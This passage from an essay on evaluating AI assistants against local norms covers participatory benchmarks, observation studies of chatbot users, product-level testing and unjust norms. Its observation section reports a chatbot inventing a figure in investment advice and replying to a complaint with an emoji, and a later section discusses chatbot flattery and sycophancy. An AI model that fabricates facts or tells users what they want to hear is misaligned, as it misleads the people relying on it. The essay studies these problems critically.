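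None of the participants were high-school students, the assistant's intended users, and Soni and colleagues say that the results represent neither community. The researchers also still had some influence on the results, because early participants used labels such as "summary" and "introduction" and moved on to values only after the researchers improved the training. The pilot produced lists of axes but didn't score assistants on them, so it doesn't show whether such scores would change which assistant a school should choose.

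In *Samiksha*, a larger project described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), civil society organisations and users in India help decide what a test of health chatbots covers and how to score the answers. For another larger project, *UPDESH* (2025), researchers worked with a non-profit organisation to collect 4,399 questions in 11 Indian languages about health, education, finance and law, and used them in 91,982 comparisons between models. Collecting questions on this scale is easier than getting thousands of people to agree on criteria.

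The cost depends on how much participants have to do. CALMA paid $17 an hour. *Botender* (2025) paid each participant $100 for a five-day study in which online communities designed a bot's tasks to suit their own norms. At that rate, paying ten people from each of 50 communities would cost $50,000, not counting the researchers' time.

Separate criteria also make results hard to compare. If one community scores an assistant on empathy and another scores it on citations, a 7 from each doesn't show which community it serves better. Adding a few shared criteria to the local ones would allow some comparison, though people might still interpret the shared ones differently, as the two groups did with bias.

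### Observing people with an assistant

Raters usually judge situations that someone else has described, but observation can show which situations arise and what people do after the conversation ends. Schwartz, in *Shifting the AI Evaluation Lens*, contrasts prescriptive evaluation, which applies criteria chosen in advance, with descriptive evaluation, which records how people use a system. Schwartz recommends starting with "thick description", an account of an exchange's context and implicit meaning, so that evaluators can base their criteria on what they find. Hymes asked linguists to work in much the same way.

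For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025. The main participants, who all used chatbots daily, recorded short videos about three of their experiences. Researchers then spent about two hours with each of them at home or at work, and later interviewed 12 of them again. The study was about whether people felt more able to shape their lives, but some cases show what a transcript can leave out.

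Sal, an American medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and later found out it had made up an important figure. When he demanded to know how it would avoid letting him down again, it replied with a fire emoji. A rater who saw only the transcript would probably call this inappropriate, but Sal laughed it off, saying the chatbot wasn't supposed to be reliable. His reaction shows that he wanted something different from the chatbot than most raters would assume, although it doesn't make the emoji a good reply.

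Two other participants had different relationships with their chatbots. Angela, who had recently lost a parent, called hers a "big sister" and talked to it about grief. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore, used his for administrative work and avoided emotional topics. If each asked for help with a message to a bereaved colleague and the chatbot asked how they were coping, Angela might welcome the question, but Nathan might find it intrusive.

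Observation can also reveal misfit that builds up over a long session. Lila often got stuck asking a chatbot to revise the same work email, then blamed herself for wasting time. Each revision might have scored well on its own, but a reply saying the email was ready to send might have suited her better.

Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and made up of unusually keen users. Participants also chose which experiences to record, so the study may have missed mistakes they found embarrassing or too minor to mention. In each country, the researchers interviewed four participants with a friend or relative, which could reveal differences between what people said and what others had seen them do.

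Protecting privacy can remove the evidence an evaluator needs. The researchers used pseudonyms, asked participants not to give identifying information and left revealing details out of quotations. This was sensible, but a published case about the daughter might lack the details of her father's illness that made a reply right or wrong. Automated analysis of conversation logs, such as Anthropic's Clio, can cover many more people but can't show what those people did after the conversation.

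### Testing a model and testing a product

People use products, which add a system prompt, memory, tools and a screen to a model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the point as a formula:

> B = f(M, S, C)

Here B is how the product behaves, M is the model, S is everything the developer builds around it, and C is the setting, including its users and whoever oversees it. Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before answering. A test of the model alone would give both clinics the same score.

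The argument shows that model tests can miss something, but how much they miss depends on how far S and C change behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three models with four sets of instructions and had coders score 180 transcripts. One measure scored, from 0 to 2, how well a response helped the user check it. Instructions to provide such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt that works with one model will work with another.

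For GPT-4o, though, a test without the special instructions would have predicted this score. The experiment also varied instructions without involving real clinics or patients, so a developer could learn the same thing by testing a model with the product's own system prompt. Such a test is much cheaper than a field study and would have shown whether the cancer question came from a revision app.

The researchers also examined what 16 benchmarks measure. None scored whether a response helped users check it, and only one, CURATe, scored whether a model considered facts about the particular user. They mostly chose well-known general benchmarks and left out newer tests of fit such as BenchPreS, so these figures probably overstate the gap.

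Field tests of products can give different results from tests with prepared prompts. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested seven applications from five organisations. NIST (2025) gives example risk scores for three of them, from 0 to 10, where higher is worse:

| Application | Prepared prompts | People trying to break it | People using it for a task |
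|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that avoids spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The travel planner and TV guide looked riskier when people used them for a task than they did with prepared prompts, while the meal planner looked much safer. The prepared prompts may explain the meal planner's result. They included requests for a barbecue suitable for someone with coeliac disease and for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", while people in the field test planned meals around their own needs. Both scores could be accurate, since the prepared prompts tested awkward requests and the field test covered more ordinary ones.

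Even in the field test, users and trained annotators disagreed. The TV guide's risk score was 5.00 based on users' answers and 3.58 based on annotators', while the travel planner's was 1.67 based on users' answers and 3.06 based on annotators'. The participants were also following study instructions rather than using the applications for their own needs. NIST warns against comparing the three applications, because each had a different task.

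Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that comparability matters and propose testing every model with the same few sets of instructions. This would make the results comparable, but a product with different instructions would still need its own test. The planning manual that NIST published in September 2026 for evaluations like its pilot should at least make them easier to repeat consistently.

### When the local norm is unjust

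An evaluation could measure a community's norms perfectly and still reward bad behaviour. Leibo and colleagues call this problem "pathological appropriateness". For example, people once considered it appropriate to own slaves. Under an authoritarian government, a norm against discussing politics can keep people from learning how many others oppose the regime.

Some cases are much less obvious. Research has found that women are more likely than men to volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks, to be asked to do them, and to agree when asked. Suppose a manager asks an assistant who should take the minutes, and it suggests the only woman on the team. If her colleagues find this natural, their ratings will make the suggestion seem appropriate.

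Measuring fit by approval can also reward flattery. Sheilagh, a musician in the study by Beacock and colleagues, said her chatbot seemed "invested in my growth" and reminded her of her good qualities. She may have needed the encouragement, or the chatbot may have praised her whatever she did. We can't tell which from her approval, because she would probably have enjoyed either.

Sycophancy is when a model tells users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with their political views. Leibo and colleagues aren't sure, but think it might make people's views more extreme. A social media feed can make a view look popular among a user's friends, but a chatbot's agreement isn't evidence of what those friends think. Leibo and colleagues also know of no evidence that making chatbots neutral reduces polarisation, and some users find neutrality inappropriate when they expect the chatbot to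 take a side.

Evaluators can collect more than users' approval. In one study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants state their opinion and their confidence in it before each of three conversations with a chatbot. Afterwards they report their opinion again and describe the experience. Evaluators can then distinguish a chatbot that people like from one that also changes their minds, though neither result shows whether the new opinion is better founded.

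The best reply to these objections is that fit is one standard among several. Oh and colleagues say that recognising how much norms vary doesn't mean accepting all of them uncritically. Telling the daughter that most people recover from stage 4 pancreatic cancer might comfort her more than the brief answer does, and many relatives might prefer it. But it would be false, and a high score for fit shouldn't make up for that.

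Averaging the scores would let good fit make up for dishonesty. An answer that scored 10 for fit and 2 for honesty would tie with one that scored 6 on both. An evaluator can avoid this by setting minimum scores for honesty and safety and comparing fit only among the answers that meet them. The dense answer and the brief one would both pass on honesty, so the evaluator would still need to compare them on fit.

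The case is harder if the father asks the question himself, in a community where most people think the family should decide what a patient hears. A reassuring lie would follow the local norm but fail the evaluation's standard of honesty. Asking him how much he wants to know would meet that standard, and some of his relatives might accept it. If he then says he wants the truth, no answer will satisfy both him and a family that wants to keep it from him. The assistant should tell him the truth, and the evaluation should record that many people in his community would disapprove.

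Minimum scores for honesty and safety wouldn't catch the suggestion about the minutes, which contains no false statement and does little harm on any one occasion. A paired scenario might catch it, if the assistant made a different suggestion when only the names changed. An evaluator could also report the ratings of the people a norm disadvantages separately from everyone else's. If the woman who always takes the minutes objects and her five colleagues don't, the average of all six ratings will mostly reflect her colleagues' views.

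The minimum scores also depend on norms, and communities disagree about what counts as harm and whom to trust about facts. Leibo and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle these disputes from a neutral position. A developer still has to choose, and publishing the minimum scores separately from the ratings of fit would let people see which of the two they disagree with.
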